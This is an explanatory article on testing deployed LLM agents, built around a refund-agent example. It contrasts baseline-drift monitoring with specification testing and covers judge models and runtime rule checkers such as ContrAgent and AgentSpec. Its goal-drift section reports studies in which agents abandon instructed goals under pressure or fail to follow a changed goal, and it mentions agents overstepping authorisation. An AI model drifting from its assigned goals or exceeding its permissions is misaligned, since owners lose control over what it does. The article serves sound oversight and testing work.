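# Baseline-drift monitoring and specification testing for deployed LLM agents

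## Deployed agents and the problem of judging their behaviour

Baseline-drift monitoring and specification testing are two ways to check a language-model agent after deployment. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action. The agent reads a request, calls other software, reads the result, and continues until it has an answer or passes the matter to a person. Companies use agents to write code, analyse data and deal with customers. Baseline-drift monitoring checks whether an agent's current runs differ from a saved set that people judged acceptable at an earlier date. Specification testing checks its runs against a written statement of what it must or must not do.

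Baseline-drift monitoring and specification testing both come from ordinary software testing, where a program usually returns the same output for the same input and a tester can compare two values. An agent can take different actions on identical requests, and its behaviour can shift even when its owner has changed nothing. This makes it hard to decide whether a run is wrong.

### An agent and its trace

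*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report on testing agents after a change, defines an agent by its instructions, its tools, its language model (including the version and sampling settings) and its control code. The control code repeatedly reads the model's output, runs whichever tool that output names and returns the result to the model, and it decides when to stop. If any one of these parts is replaced, testers have a different agent to test, even if the product keeps its name.

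Take a refund agent in an online shop. Its instructions contain the shop's rule: refund up to 200 dollars if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery, and hand every other case to a person. It has three tools, one that looks up an order, one that pays a refund and one that escalates the case. A customer writes that the kettle in order A173 arrived broken. The complete record of the run, its trace, might look like this:

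| Step | Action | Tool and arguments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call a tool | Look up order: A173 | Kettle, 48 dollars, delivered 12 days ago |
| 2 | Reason | None | 12 days is within 30 and 48 dollars is under 200, so a refund is due |
| 3 | Call a tool | Pay refund: A173, 48 dollars | Payment confirmed |
| 4 | Respond | None | Message telling the customer to expect the money |

Bhardwaj formally defines a step as an action, a tool, an output and a cost (in tokens, time or money), with no separate field for the arguments. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, defines a trace as a list of tool calls, each with its arguments, followed by the final reply. The refund agent's arguments need to be recorded because it calls the same tool to pay 48 dollars as it does to pay 480 dollars.

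### What can change the agent's behaviour

Some changes come from the owner, most obviously new wording in the instructions. The owner can also change a tool's description, which the model relies on to judge when to call the tool. An owner who sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model can move the line between them, so that some customers deal with a different model. Edits to the control code can also affect behaviour. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on variability that also uses a refund-support agent, lists parser rules, retries, timeouts and fallback paths among the things that can change which action the agent finally takes.

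Other changes happen without any edit by the owner. Most owners rent their model, and the provider can replace the model version or alter the software that serves it. The live data that tools return can also change. If the courier's system began to put the dispatch date in the field that used to hold the delivery date, the refund agent would count from too early a day and hand over cases that it ought to pay, even though its instructions and model had not changed. Similarly, an agent that keeps notes on past conversations gives the model a different text to read each month, so a second call does not really repeat the first, as Hydari and Iqbal point out.

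A change in the mix of requests can also change how often an agent escalates. Suppose the refund agent escalates every request about an order older than 30 days and one in ten of the rest. When old orders make up a tenth of requests, it escalates 19% of cases. When they make up three tenths, perhaps after the holidays, it escalates 37%. A chart of escalations would show the rate nearly doubling, even though the agent still handled each kind of request the same way.

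It is harder to establish how often providers cause trouble in practice. Bhardwaj opens with a ticket-routing agent whose accuracy falls from 93% to 71% within days because the provider updated the model without notice. Bhardwaj presents this as a daily problem for engineering teams but names no company or incident, so the figures are only illustrative.

Hydari and Iqbal pair each source of variation with a way to hold it constant. A tester can freeze the text that the model receives, or record a tool's outputs and replay them. This helps with diagnosis. If the refund agent escalates the kettle case today even when it receives the order data recorded last month, the order database is not the cause. Fixing the random seed controls much less, because it cannot stop a database row from changing or make a provider reproduce last month's serving conditions.

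### Why the same request can produce different runs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T is a setting that concentrates probability on the top-scoring token when it is low and spreads probability across more tokens when it is high. The software then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which the support agent has four possible first actions, each treated as one token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

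| First action | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, this agent escalates immediately in about one run in five, although looking up the order is clearly its most likely first action. Two runs of the same request would begin with different actions about 53% of the time at temperature 1 and about 24% of the time at temperature 0.5. A different token, which in a chatbot often changes only the phrasing, can lead an agent to make a different tool call. That call returns different data, which the model reads before it chooses its next step.

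Hosted models vary even when the temperature is set to zero, which makes the software always take the top-scoring token. A server processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes varying batch size as the largest source of this nondeterminism, following work by the company Thinking Machines Lab. Willison (2025), quoting the same work, notes that models served from chips other than graphics processors have the problem too. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference is enough to swap them, and everything after that token can diverge. Owners who run the model on their own machines can fix this by installing arithmetic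 routines that give the same result whatever the batch size, but those who rent the model have to take what the provider offers.

The leftover variation is large enough to measure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers 60,000 traces, from ten repeats of every configuration. At temperature 1, the model DeepSWE-preview solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of its tasks, depending on the repeat. At temperature zero it solved far fewer, between 18.2% and 21.4%, but the range was almost as wide. The standard deviation of Qwen3-32B's score rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points when the temperature was lowered from 0.6 to zero. Each of these scores averages 500 tasks, so the result on any one task can change between repeats far more often than the spread in scores suggests.

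Yagubyan measured which parts of a trace differ between repeated runs. Six models each ran 19 office tasks ten times, giving 1,140 traces, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from one. This similarity averaged 0.87. Argument overlap, the share of name-and-value pairs that two runs had in common, averaged 0.69. Part of the gap arises because two runs that call different tools at the same step also score zero on arguments. Final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so a test that compares the text of replies would fail on almost every run. Argument overlap averaged 0.52 on tasks that Yagubyan had deliberately left underspecified, against 0.72 on the others.

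Yagubyan also scored every trace for correctness. When tool order was stable across runs (a similarity of 0.90 or more), 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was less stable. Variation in arguments was not significantly related to correctness, and Yagubyan calls it benign. That is believable for office tasks, where "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the refund agent, where the amount of money is an argument. Yagubyan is an independent researcher who worked alone and used temperature 1 for every run. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind the current ones, so the sizes of these effects may have changed.

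### The oracle problem

None of this variation is a fault in itself. To call a run wrong, a tester needs something to judge it by, which software testing calls an oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to William Howden's work of 1978 and survey 694 publications on the subject. They define an oracle as a function that takes a sequence of inputs and observed responses and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if not. The function may be partial, meaning that it returns no verdict for some behaviour. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding such a function. It has long held back automated testing, because a machine can generate thousands of test inputs but someone still has to know what the outputs should be.

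Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) describes programs that are hard to test because they were written to find answers nobody has yet. The refund agent is partly like this, because if the shop had a reliable procedure for deciding every free-text complaint, it would use that instead of the agent. But a tester can still check a good deal without knowing the ideal answer, for instance that the agent never pays more than the price of the order. Bhardwaj adds a difficulty particular to agents, that a request often has a range of acceptable responses. For example, asking the customer for a photograph of the kettle before looking up the order may be just as good as what the agent did in the trace above.

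Barr and colleagues sort the literature by where the oracle comes from. A specified oracle compares behaviour with a formal statement of what the system should do, such as the 30-day rule written as code. A derived oracle draws on an earlier version of the system, its past runs, its documentation, or a second program that another team wrote for the same job. Derived oracles also include metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the outputs of several runs should relate. For example, the refund agent should reach the same decision if the customer rewords the complaint, and a tester can check that without knowing which decision is right. An implicit oracle catches behaviour that is wrong in nearly any program, such as a crash. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to read the trace and judge it, and research aims to reduce that work.

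The specification is a specified oracle for the agent, and the saved record is a derived one. Using the saved record this way is a form of regression testing, which checks whether a new version has broken existing functions. Barr and colleagues observe that regression testing relies on the unstated assumption that the previous version can serve as the oracle. For an agent, this means trusting that people were right to accept the old runs and that the same behaviour is still wanted.

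Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as useful but fallible aids to a decision. They fail in two ways. In a miss, the tester believes that the program passed although it did something wrong. For example, the refund agent pays the correct 48 dollars but insults the customer, and a specification that covers only dates and amounts accepts the run. In a false alarm, the tester believes that the program failed although it behaved properly. This happens when the agent starts settling cases in three steps instead of five and a comparison with the saved record flags the difference. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, which rules out misses, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, which rules out false alarms. They add that oracles cannot in general be both.

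### Judge models

Code can check a date or an amount, but it cannot easily tell whether a reply is polite or whether two differently worded explanations mean the same thing. For that, testers often use a judge model, a language model that grades or compares the outputs of another model. In specification testing, it can grade a trace against the refund rule. In drift monitoring, it can compare a new trace with a saved one and report whether they differ in any way that matters. The standard still comes from the rule or the saved trace, plus anything the judge's instructions add.

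A judge model's output can vary between runs, just as the agent's can. Bhardwaj handles this by treating agent and judge together as one random process, which is sound but combines their errors into a single number. Suppose the refund agent behaves acceptably in 95% of runs and the judge grades correctly 90% of the time, whether the run is good or bad. The measured pass rate is then 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%, nine points below the true rate. If an update to the judge lowers its accuracy to 85%, the measured rate drops to 81.5%, and the agent appears to have got worse although it has not changed. Asking the judge several times about the same trace and taking the majority helps if its mistakes are independent, but not if it misreads the 30-day rule, because it will probably misread it the same way each time.

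## The two questions and how their answers can differ

Kindlmann (2026), in *Your agent can still pass and still be drifting*, distinguishes the two checks for agents. Traditional testing checks an output against today's requirement, while drift detection checks whether behaviour is "materially different from the behavior we previously considered acceptable". Kindlmann has an interest in promoting KindLM, his open-source program for testing agents, which offers both kinds of check and whose configuration appears in the post. The distinction does not depend on the tool, and notation can make it exact.

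### Definitions

The agent's behaviour on a request x is a probability distribution A(x) over traces, and each run draws one trace τ from it.

A specification supplies a condition φ that is either true or false of any trace. For the refund agent, φ might be that the run follows the shop's refund rule. A specification test of a single run checks whether τ satisfies φ. A specification test of the agent checks whether

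P[τ satisfies φ] ≥ θ

where θ is the lowest success rate that the owner will tolerate. Bhardwaj proposes this inequality as a replacement for the ordinary software test, which requires the output to equal a fixed value. The reason for a probability is that the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has touched the system, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. The owner chooses θ rule by rule. A shop might be content with polite replies in 95% of runs but want no payments at all above the limit. In that case θ is 1, and one bad trace is enough to fail the agent.

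A baseline comparison needs a set B of traces that people accepted at a known date, a set C of current traces, a measure of distance d, and a tolerance ε. It raises an alert when

d(C, B) > ε

One simple distance is the absolute difference between how often a feature occurs in B and how often it occurs in C. The feature might be whether the agent looked up the order before replying. A tester can also compare one new trace with the most similar trace in B, but this method can miss changes in frequency. If 2% of the accepted runs skipped the lookup, a new run that skips it has a close match in B and looks normal, even if such runs are now ten times as common.

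The condition φ classifies every possible trace as acceptable or unacceptable, including traces nobody has imagined, while the set B contains only runs that somebody approved. People who approved a five-step refund in March may never have seen a three-step one, so their approval doesn't rule it out. A distance above ε therefore means the agent has moved away from the approved behaviour, and someone still has to check whether the new behaviour is worse.

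### The four combinations

Suppose the shop accepted 500 of the refund agent's traces in March, and in 98% of them the agent looked up the order before its first reply. The shop tolerates a change of up to 5 percentage points in any feature it tracks. Its specification covers who gets a refund and caps the refund at what the customer paid, but it doesn't require a lookup.

| Combination | Current behaviour | Specification test | Baseline comparison |
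|---|---|---|---|
| Within specification, unchanged | Looks up the order first in 97% of runs and decides every case correctly | Pass | No alert |
| Within specification, changed | Looks up the order first in 80% of runs and decides every case correctly | Pass | Alert |
| Outside specification, unchanged | Refunds the list price to customers who used a discount code, in 7% of runs, as it did in March | Fail | No alert |
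| Outside specification, changed | Pays refunds above 200 dollars in 8% of runs, after paying none in March | Fail | Alert |

When the agent is within specification and unchanged, neither check gives the owner anything to act on. The agent may still have problems that both checks miss. For example, an agent that was curt with customers in March and is still curt will pass both checks if no rule covers tone.

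The fall from 98% to 80% follows Kindlmann's example of a support agent that starts answering one request in five without checking the order. The refund agent can skip the lookup and still decide correctly. If an honest customer writes that the kettle cost 48 dollars and came last week, and the agent takes this on trust, it makes a payment that the rule allows. Kindlmann describes such an agent as accumulating risk, and in this case he is right, because the next customer may lie. The same fall could also have a harmless cause. If the shop's web form began attaching the order details to each message, a separate lookup would be unnecessary. The distance is 18 points in both cases, so somebody has to read the traces to tell them apart. If the owner then adds a rule that the agent must call the lookup tool before replying, the same traces fall outside the specification, although the agent has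 done nothing new.

The discount fault has been present since launch. Reviewers of the March traces saw a price of $48 and a refund of $48, and approved the traces without noticing a separate field showing that the customer had paid $38. A baseline comparison can't find this fault, however many runs it uses, because the current runs match the accepted ones. But it will raise an alert when somebody fixes the fault, because 7% of runs will then differ from the baseline.

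Payments above 200 dollars trigger both checks. The specification test identifies the broken rule, and the comparison shows that the agent followed it in March, which narrows the search to what has changed since. But two alerts in the same week may have different causes. An agent that had the old discount fault and had recently started skipping lookups would also trigger both checks, and its owner would be wrong to blame the recent change for the overpayments.

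### Control limits and specification limits

Factories faced this distinction long before software existed. By about 1870 manufacturers had stopped trying to make parts exactly alike and instead set two limits, L1 and L2, between which a measurement had to fall. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, calls this an end requirement because an inspector applies it to the finished part. He dates a second pair of limits, A and B, to 1924. Engineers compute these control limits from measurements of the process itself, and they usually lie inside L1 and L2. A part that falls outside A and B but inside L1 and L2 still conforms, and the factory can sell it, but the measurement is a reason to look for a cause in the process before it spoils later parts.

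Suppose the shop requires the refund agent to reply within 60 seconds, and the agent has been taking between 12 and 20. A reply that takes 35 seconds meets the requirement but falls outside the agent's usual range, which is a good reason to find out what happened.

Control limits concern a process over time, and Shewhart shows how this differs from judging items one by one with nine measurements of the density of oxygen, ranging from 1.42891 to 1.42900. They look random in the order they occurred, but if they had arrived in ascending order, an engineer would suspect a steady shift. An inspector who compares each value with fixed limits would reach the same nine verdicts in either case.

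But the analogy with a baseline is imperfect, because a baseline must contain behaviour that people judged acceptable, while a controlled process only has to be predictable. Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, defines a phenomenon as controlled when past experience allows people to predict, at least within limits, how it will vary. A machine that reliably turns out 5% defective parts is under control in this sense. The statistician Donald Wheeler, in a 1997 column for Quality Digest, calls this situation a "threshold state". His four states combine conforming or nonconforming product with a predictable or unpredictable process, much like the table above. For the threshold state, he suggests adjusting the process or, as a last resort and with the customer's approval, changing the specification. The shop has the same options with its discount fault. It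 can correct the agent, or decide that refunding the list price is cheap goodwill and rewrite the rule.

Wheeler calls a process that is unpredictable but still conforming "the brink of chaos", because defective parts may appear at any moment. He would have the factory find and remove the cause of the variation. This is sensible for a lathe, where nobody wants the variation, but it works less well for an agent, whose owner may prefer to keep a harmless change, such as issuing the same refund in fewer steps, and update the baseline.

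### Characterization tests

A closer analogue of the baseline comparison in programming is the characterization test, which documents what code actually does. Feathers observes in *Characterization Testing* that most tests check correctness, which assumes that the programmer knows what the code is supposed to do. With old code, the programmer often doesn't know, so Feathers proposes characterization tests instead. The programmer writes a test that is bound to fail, runs it, and pastes the value the code returned into the test as the expected result. The test then fails whenever that behaviour changes.

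Feathers demonstrates this with a function that appears to strip formatting tags from text. Given an empty pair of angle brackets, the function returns nothing. Whether that is a bug depends on the context, and if nobody has decided, Feathers would usually keep the test as a record. *Empirical Characterization Testing* (2025) also cautions that the recorded behaviour is not necessarily correct or desirable.

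Feathers nevertheless gives old behaviour considerable authority. In *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, he writes that in nearly every legacy system, what the system does matters more than what it is supposed to do (quoted in alvarogarcia7's 2016 blog post *Quote characterization tests*). The post on characterization testing recounts how Feathers, as a beginner, fixed a bug and users complained because they had come to depend on the bug. He concludes that, in a way, a system in production "becomes its own specification".

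If that were literally true, the two checks would be the same. The story supports the narrower claim that old behaviour is evidence of what users rely on. Customers with discount codes might well complain when the refund agent stops overpaying them. The shop should know this before it fixes the agent, but it is still entitled to fix it.

A baseline for an agent differs from a characterization test in two ways. First, the comparison needs a tolerance, because the exact equality that a characterization test usually requires is too strict for an agent. Second, the traces in B have been reviewed in some way, whereas a programmer can record old code's output without judging it. The value of that review depends on what the reviewers looked at, as the discount fault shows.

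### Borderline cases

Many tests combine a requirement with a record, and their names don't reliably show which check they perform. It helps to ask whether a dispute about the verdict would be settled by someone's decision about what the agent should do or by a record of what it did.

A test file pairs the broken-kettle request with a stored reference answer, "refund 48 dollars". If an employee worked out that answer from the refund rule, the test is a specification test for one input, and a mismatch means the agent broke the rule. If a script copied the answer from the agent's output in March, a mismatch means only that the agent now answers differently. The two files can be identical, so the owner needs to note where each answer came from. Often the origin is mixed. For example, an employee may have checked the amount in a copied answer but not its wording. The amount is then a specification,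 while the wording only records what the agent said in March. A test that requires both to match will treat a change in wording as seriously as a wrong payment.

**A pass rate compared with last month's.** Suppose 96% of the refund agent's runs satisfied the specification last month and 91% do so now. The shop requires at least 90%, so the agent passes its specification test. Bhardwaj also defines a regression, as a new pass rate that lies below the old one by more than a margin δ:

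p_new < p_base − δ

With δ at 3 points, 91% is below 93%, so the agent has regressed, although the formula doesn't account for both rates being estimates from a limited number of runs. This is a baseline comparison because, although each run is graded against the specification, the resulting pass rate is compared with last month's. It detects only declines, so a rise to 99% raises no alert. It also misses any change that the specification doesn't cover, such as the skipped lookups. Unlike a fixed requirement, the threshold is lower when last month's pass rate was lower, so an agent that passed 70% of the time last month may pass 69% of the time now without an alert.

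The 96% figure could also become a requirement. If the owner decides that customers should never get worse service than they had last month, θ becomes 0.96, and the old traces are no longer needed to justify it. Quality engineers are used to this ambiguity because a control chart looks the same whether it tests a process against a desired value or a value established from past data. Maghsoodloo's course notes describe both uses.

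Suppose a program reads the 500 accepted traces, finds that every refund followed an order lookup, and proposes the rule "look up the order before paying". Until the owner adopts the rule, it only summarizes the record, and an agent that breaks it has only done something new. Once the owner has considered and adopted it, it belongs to the specification, even though it came from old traces. The owner needs to review each proposal carefully because the same program would also find that refunds always equal the list price, and would propose the discount fault as a rule. An employee who accepts 200 such proposals in an afternoon has probably approved a few faults as requirements.

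Asking a judge model whether the new answer is as good as the old one is mainly a baseline comparison, because the old answer sets the bar. It also partly tests quality, since the judge must apply some standard of what makes an answer good. If the agent wrongly refused a refund in March and refuses it again today just as courteously, the judge can correctly report that the new answer is as good. If the March answer was unusually thorough and today's is only adequate, the judge reports a decline even though the agent broke no rule. Like Bhardwaj's formula, this comparison works in one direction. The judge's standard acts as an unwritten specification, which the owner would do well to write down. The judge can instead be given the refund rule and asked whether the new answer complies with it, with the old answer attached only as an illustration. That small change to the prompt makes the check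 a specification test. KindLM's drift check leaves quality out and scores only how much the outputs differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different.

### Changes in the requests

The definition of A(x) fixes the request, and a comparison of raw traffic does not. The overall rate of any action is an average over kinds of request:

overall rate = Σ (share of requests of kind x) × (rate of the action on kind x)

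An owner can't tell from a change in this average alone which factor caused it. The refund agent's escalations rose from 19% to 37% over the holidays entirely because old orders grew from 10% to 30% of requests. The owner can check this by applying the new escalation rates to the old mix of requests. The result is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 10% = 19%, the same as before the holidays, so the agent itself has not drifted.

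A shift in the mix of requests can hide drift as well as imitate it. Suppose old orders shrink to 1% of requests while the agent starts escalating 18% of the rest instead of 10%. The overall rate is 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 18%, or about 19%, so a chart of escalations stays flat although the agent has become much more likely to escalate the other requests. Running the same saved requests through the agent each month avoids both mistakes, but it misses new kinds of request.

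A shift in traffic can change a specification test's pass rate, although it doesn't affect whether a single trace satisfies φ. Suppose the agent handles 99% of recent orders correctly and 80% of old ones. When old orders make up a larger share of traffic after the holidays, its overall pass rate falls from about 97% to about 93%. This is below a θ of 0.95, even though the agent hasn't changed.

### Goal drift

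Researchers also use "drift" for departures from something that people wrote down. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, is about agents that overstep what their owners authorised. Kindlmann's post supports its case for baselines with a report on goal drift, which is a different kind of drift. The post also credits the report to "David Meinke et al.", but Rauno Arike, Elizabeth Donoway, Henning Bartsch and Marius Hobbhahn wrote it, and Meinke appears only among the works they cite.

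Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate, over time, from the objective in its instructions. Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and simulated emails and news articles then pushed towards a competing goal, such as profit. Each agent also did a run without this pressure. Let b be the share of the available budget that the agent put into goal-aligned shares without pressure, and e the share under pressure. The score for the agent's purchases is

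goal drift = b − e if e < b, and 0 otherwise

so an agent that goes from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding sentences that told the agent to ignore the competing goal reduced the scores significantly. The models, which include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, are now old, and Arike and colleagues themselves advise against using their test to compare later ones.

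They call the run without pressure a baseline, but it is a control condition, included to show what the pressure adds. It isn't a baseline in the sense used here because nobody accepted it as good behaviour. Movement towards the assigned goal scores zero, whereas a baseline comparison would count it as drift, like any other change. Everything happens within one long simulation, so the results can't show whether a deployed agent behaves differently from one month to the next.

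Subtracting the unpressured run does have a side effect. An agent that puts 60% of its budget into goal-aligned shares and 40% into the opposing kind, with or without pressure, gets a score of zero even though it never pursued its goal properly. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, use the same simulation but score the portfolio directly against the goal:

goal drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total

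The same agent scores 0.4 on this measure. The formula needs no earlier or parallel run, so it works as a specification test with a graded result.

An experiment by Menon and colleagues produced two of the four combinations. An agent spent 15 steps maximising profit, then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions and observed ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. These agents would look stable compared with their first 15 steps, but they were outside their current specification. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, so a comparison with their earlier steps would have raised an alert even though they were following the new prompt.

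## Testing against a specification

A few lines of code can check some conditions in a specification, but others need judgement. How far anyone can trust a verdict depends largely on which kind of condition it covers.

### Kinds of condition

Output format is the easiest to check. If the refund agent must give the payment tool an order number made of one letter and three digits, a short pattern can check the format. Conditions on tool calls are almost as exact. They require a call, forbid one or restrict its arguments, for example by forbidding payments above 200 dollars. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, offer a fixed vocabulary for such conditions. Each entry is a small test of a tool call, its result, the caller's permissions or a running count, and uses no language model.

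Checking a rule about the sequence of actions requires the history of the run, because a payment of 48 dollars looks the same whether or not the agent looked up the order first. If the rule is written as a fixed sequence of calls, the agent fails for asking for a photograph between the lookup and the payment. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) instead defines a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include abstentions and escalations, and any outcome in the class passes.

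Limits on cost and time are exact, but the numbers chosen are often arbitrary, and a slow server can cause an agent that is working correctly to exceed a limit. *Agent Contracts* (2026) presents a framework for writing such limits into a formal contract, with rules for dividing a budget when one agent delegates work to others.

Written rubrics are the least exact. A judge model checks the trace against a criterion such as "the reply is polite and explains the decision".

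### One refund rule as a formal condition

Suppose the shop's full rule reads: "Look up the order first. Refund up to 200 dollars, and never more than the customer paid, if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery. Hand every other case to a person." Before anyone can formalise this, the owner has to decide whether day 30 counts and whether a blender that cost 230 dollars qualifies for a partial refund of 200 dollars. If the owner decides that day 30 counts and that orders over 200 dollars go to a person, an order is eligible when the customer asked within 30 days of delivery and paid no more than 200 dollars.

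ContrAgent, built by Xiao and colleagues, uses linear temporal logic on finite traces, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including G ("at every step"), F ("now or at some later step") and U ("until"). The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", and → "if … then". The rule becomes four conditions, and a trace passes if it satisfies all of them. The table applies them to the kettle trace, where the customer paid the full 48 dollars, and to a trace with the discount fault, where the customer paid 38. The agent refunds 48 dollars in both traces.

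| Part of the rule | Condition | Customer paid 48 | Customer paid 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order first | (¬pay U lookup) ∨ G ¬pay | True | True |
| Pay only what is due | G(pay → eligible ∧ amount ≤ paid) | True | False: 48 > 38 |
| Pay eligible cases | G(lookup ∧ eligible → F pay) | True | True |
| Hand over the rest | G(lookup ∧ ¬eligible → F escalate) | True | True |
| Verdict | | Pass | Fail |

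The third condition is easy to forget, but without it an agent that escalates everything would pass. After the lookup, the agent has not yet paid an eligible customer but still can, so this condition stays open until the run ends. By contrast, the 48-dollar payment to the discount customer breaks the second condition permanently.

These formulas can still miss a payment on the wrong order. An agent that looks up order A173 and then pays out on order A174 satisfies the first condition, because nothing requires the two calls to use the same order. ContrAgent can catch this by storing the order number at the lookup and comparing it with the payment's argument, but only if someone thinks to specify that check. A language model drafts ContrAgent's formulas from English, and the software translates them back into English for a person to review. A reviewer who reads "no payment until an order lookup"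 could easily approve it without noticing that the orders can differ.

Each ContrAgent contract also separates what the agent must do from what it may assume about its surroundings. If the order system supplies the dispatch date instead of the delivery date, and a check can detect this, the report attributes the error to the order system.

### Checking before the action executes

A tester can apply these conditions to stored traces, to simulated runs, or to each action just before it executes. A stored trace shows what really happened, but checking it comes too late to stop a wrong payment. A simulation replaces the tools with prepared responses, so no real money is lost, but the scripted customers may not resemble real ones. A check before execution can stop the payment. ContrAgent uses the same formulas for live checks and stored traces, and the two agree on any rule that a single action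 can permanently violate. A rule that the agent must eventually escalate can only be checked at the end of the run.

Live checks also change the run they check. When ContrAgent blocks a call, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent may try something else. The pass rate then measures the agent and its monitor together, so an owner who wants to know how reliable the agent is on its own should also count the blocked calls.

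Xiao and colleagues compared four set-ups on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with explicit procedures that permit some tasks and forbid others. They ran the agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 40 tasks in each of seven domains.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
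| Judge model checks every call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt alone stopped 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. SOPBench is close to the best case for formal rules because it already lays out each task's procedure as a set of constraints. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, which makes the software that ContrAgent was developed from.

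Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe an earlier and simpler rule language for the same purpose. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. A rule for the discount fault could look like this:

```
rule @cap_refund
trigger pay_refund
check
  exceeds_amount_paid
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The check describes the violation, so the rule fires when the check is true. AgentSpec hooks into LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, at three points: before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent finishes. When a rule fires, AgentSpec can ask a person, ask the model to reconsider, run a different action or stop. The check is the hard part. A developer writes it as a Python function, and it has to find the amount paid in the right field.

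The evaluation covered three kinds of agent. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. It tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The paper's headline figure of over 90% holds if two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw are excluded (333 of 364, or 91%). People then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless. The rules reduced the share of dangerous instructions a robot agent carried out from as much as 79% in a category to none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. Checking the rules took under 3 milliseconds on average. These are good results, but they only show that the rules work on known dangers, because people wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the tests contained.

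### Allowing for lapses

A wrong payment is more serious than a curt sentence followed by an apology, and the specifications in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reflect this difference. The owner writes a contract in a structured text file. It contains preconditions (such as the customer having logged in), conditions on the agent's state and actions, and recovery steps. Hard conditions must hold at every step. The agent may break soft conditions, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers soon afterwards.

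An agent satisfies the contract at level (p, δ, k) if, given the preconditions,

P[every hard condition holds at every step] ≥ p

P[whenever the share of soft conditions that hold falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps] ≥ p

With ten soft conditions, p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the refund agent may break one soft condition at any time. If it breaks two or more, it must get back to no more than one within three steps. Each guarantee must hold in at least 99% of sessions.

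Bhardwaj uses a calculation to argue for recovery. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently, it completes 100 steps without a lapse in 0.99^100, or 36.6%, of sessions. If recovery repairs 95% of lapses, the share of sessions without an unrepaired lapse is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%, though the share with no lapse at all is still 36.6%. The higher figure is relevant when a lapse can be repaired, as when an agent apologizes for its tone, but not when it makes an irreversible payment. Lapses may also cluster rather than occur independently, because an agent reads its own earlier mistakes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) addresses the related problem of how reliably several contracted agents work together when their failures are not independent.

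A program called AgentAssert enforces the contracts while the agent runs. Bhardwaj tested it in 1,980 sessions, covering 200 scenarios and seven models from six vendors. Agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts "miss entirely", but an agent without a contract has no means of detecting them. The other results are more informative. Compliance with hard conditions ranged from 88% to 100%, and 88% is poor for rules that the agent must never break. Recovery succeeded in 17% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Checking added less than 10 milliseconds per action. Bhardwaj has a patent pending and offers the code and benchmark only subject to intellectual-property clearance, which makes the results harder for others to repeat.

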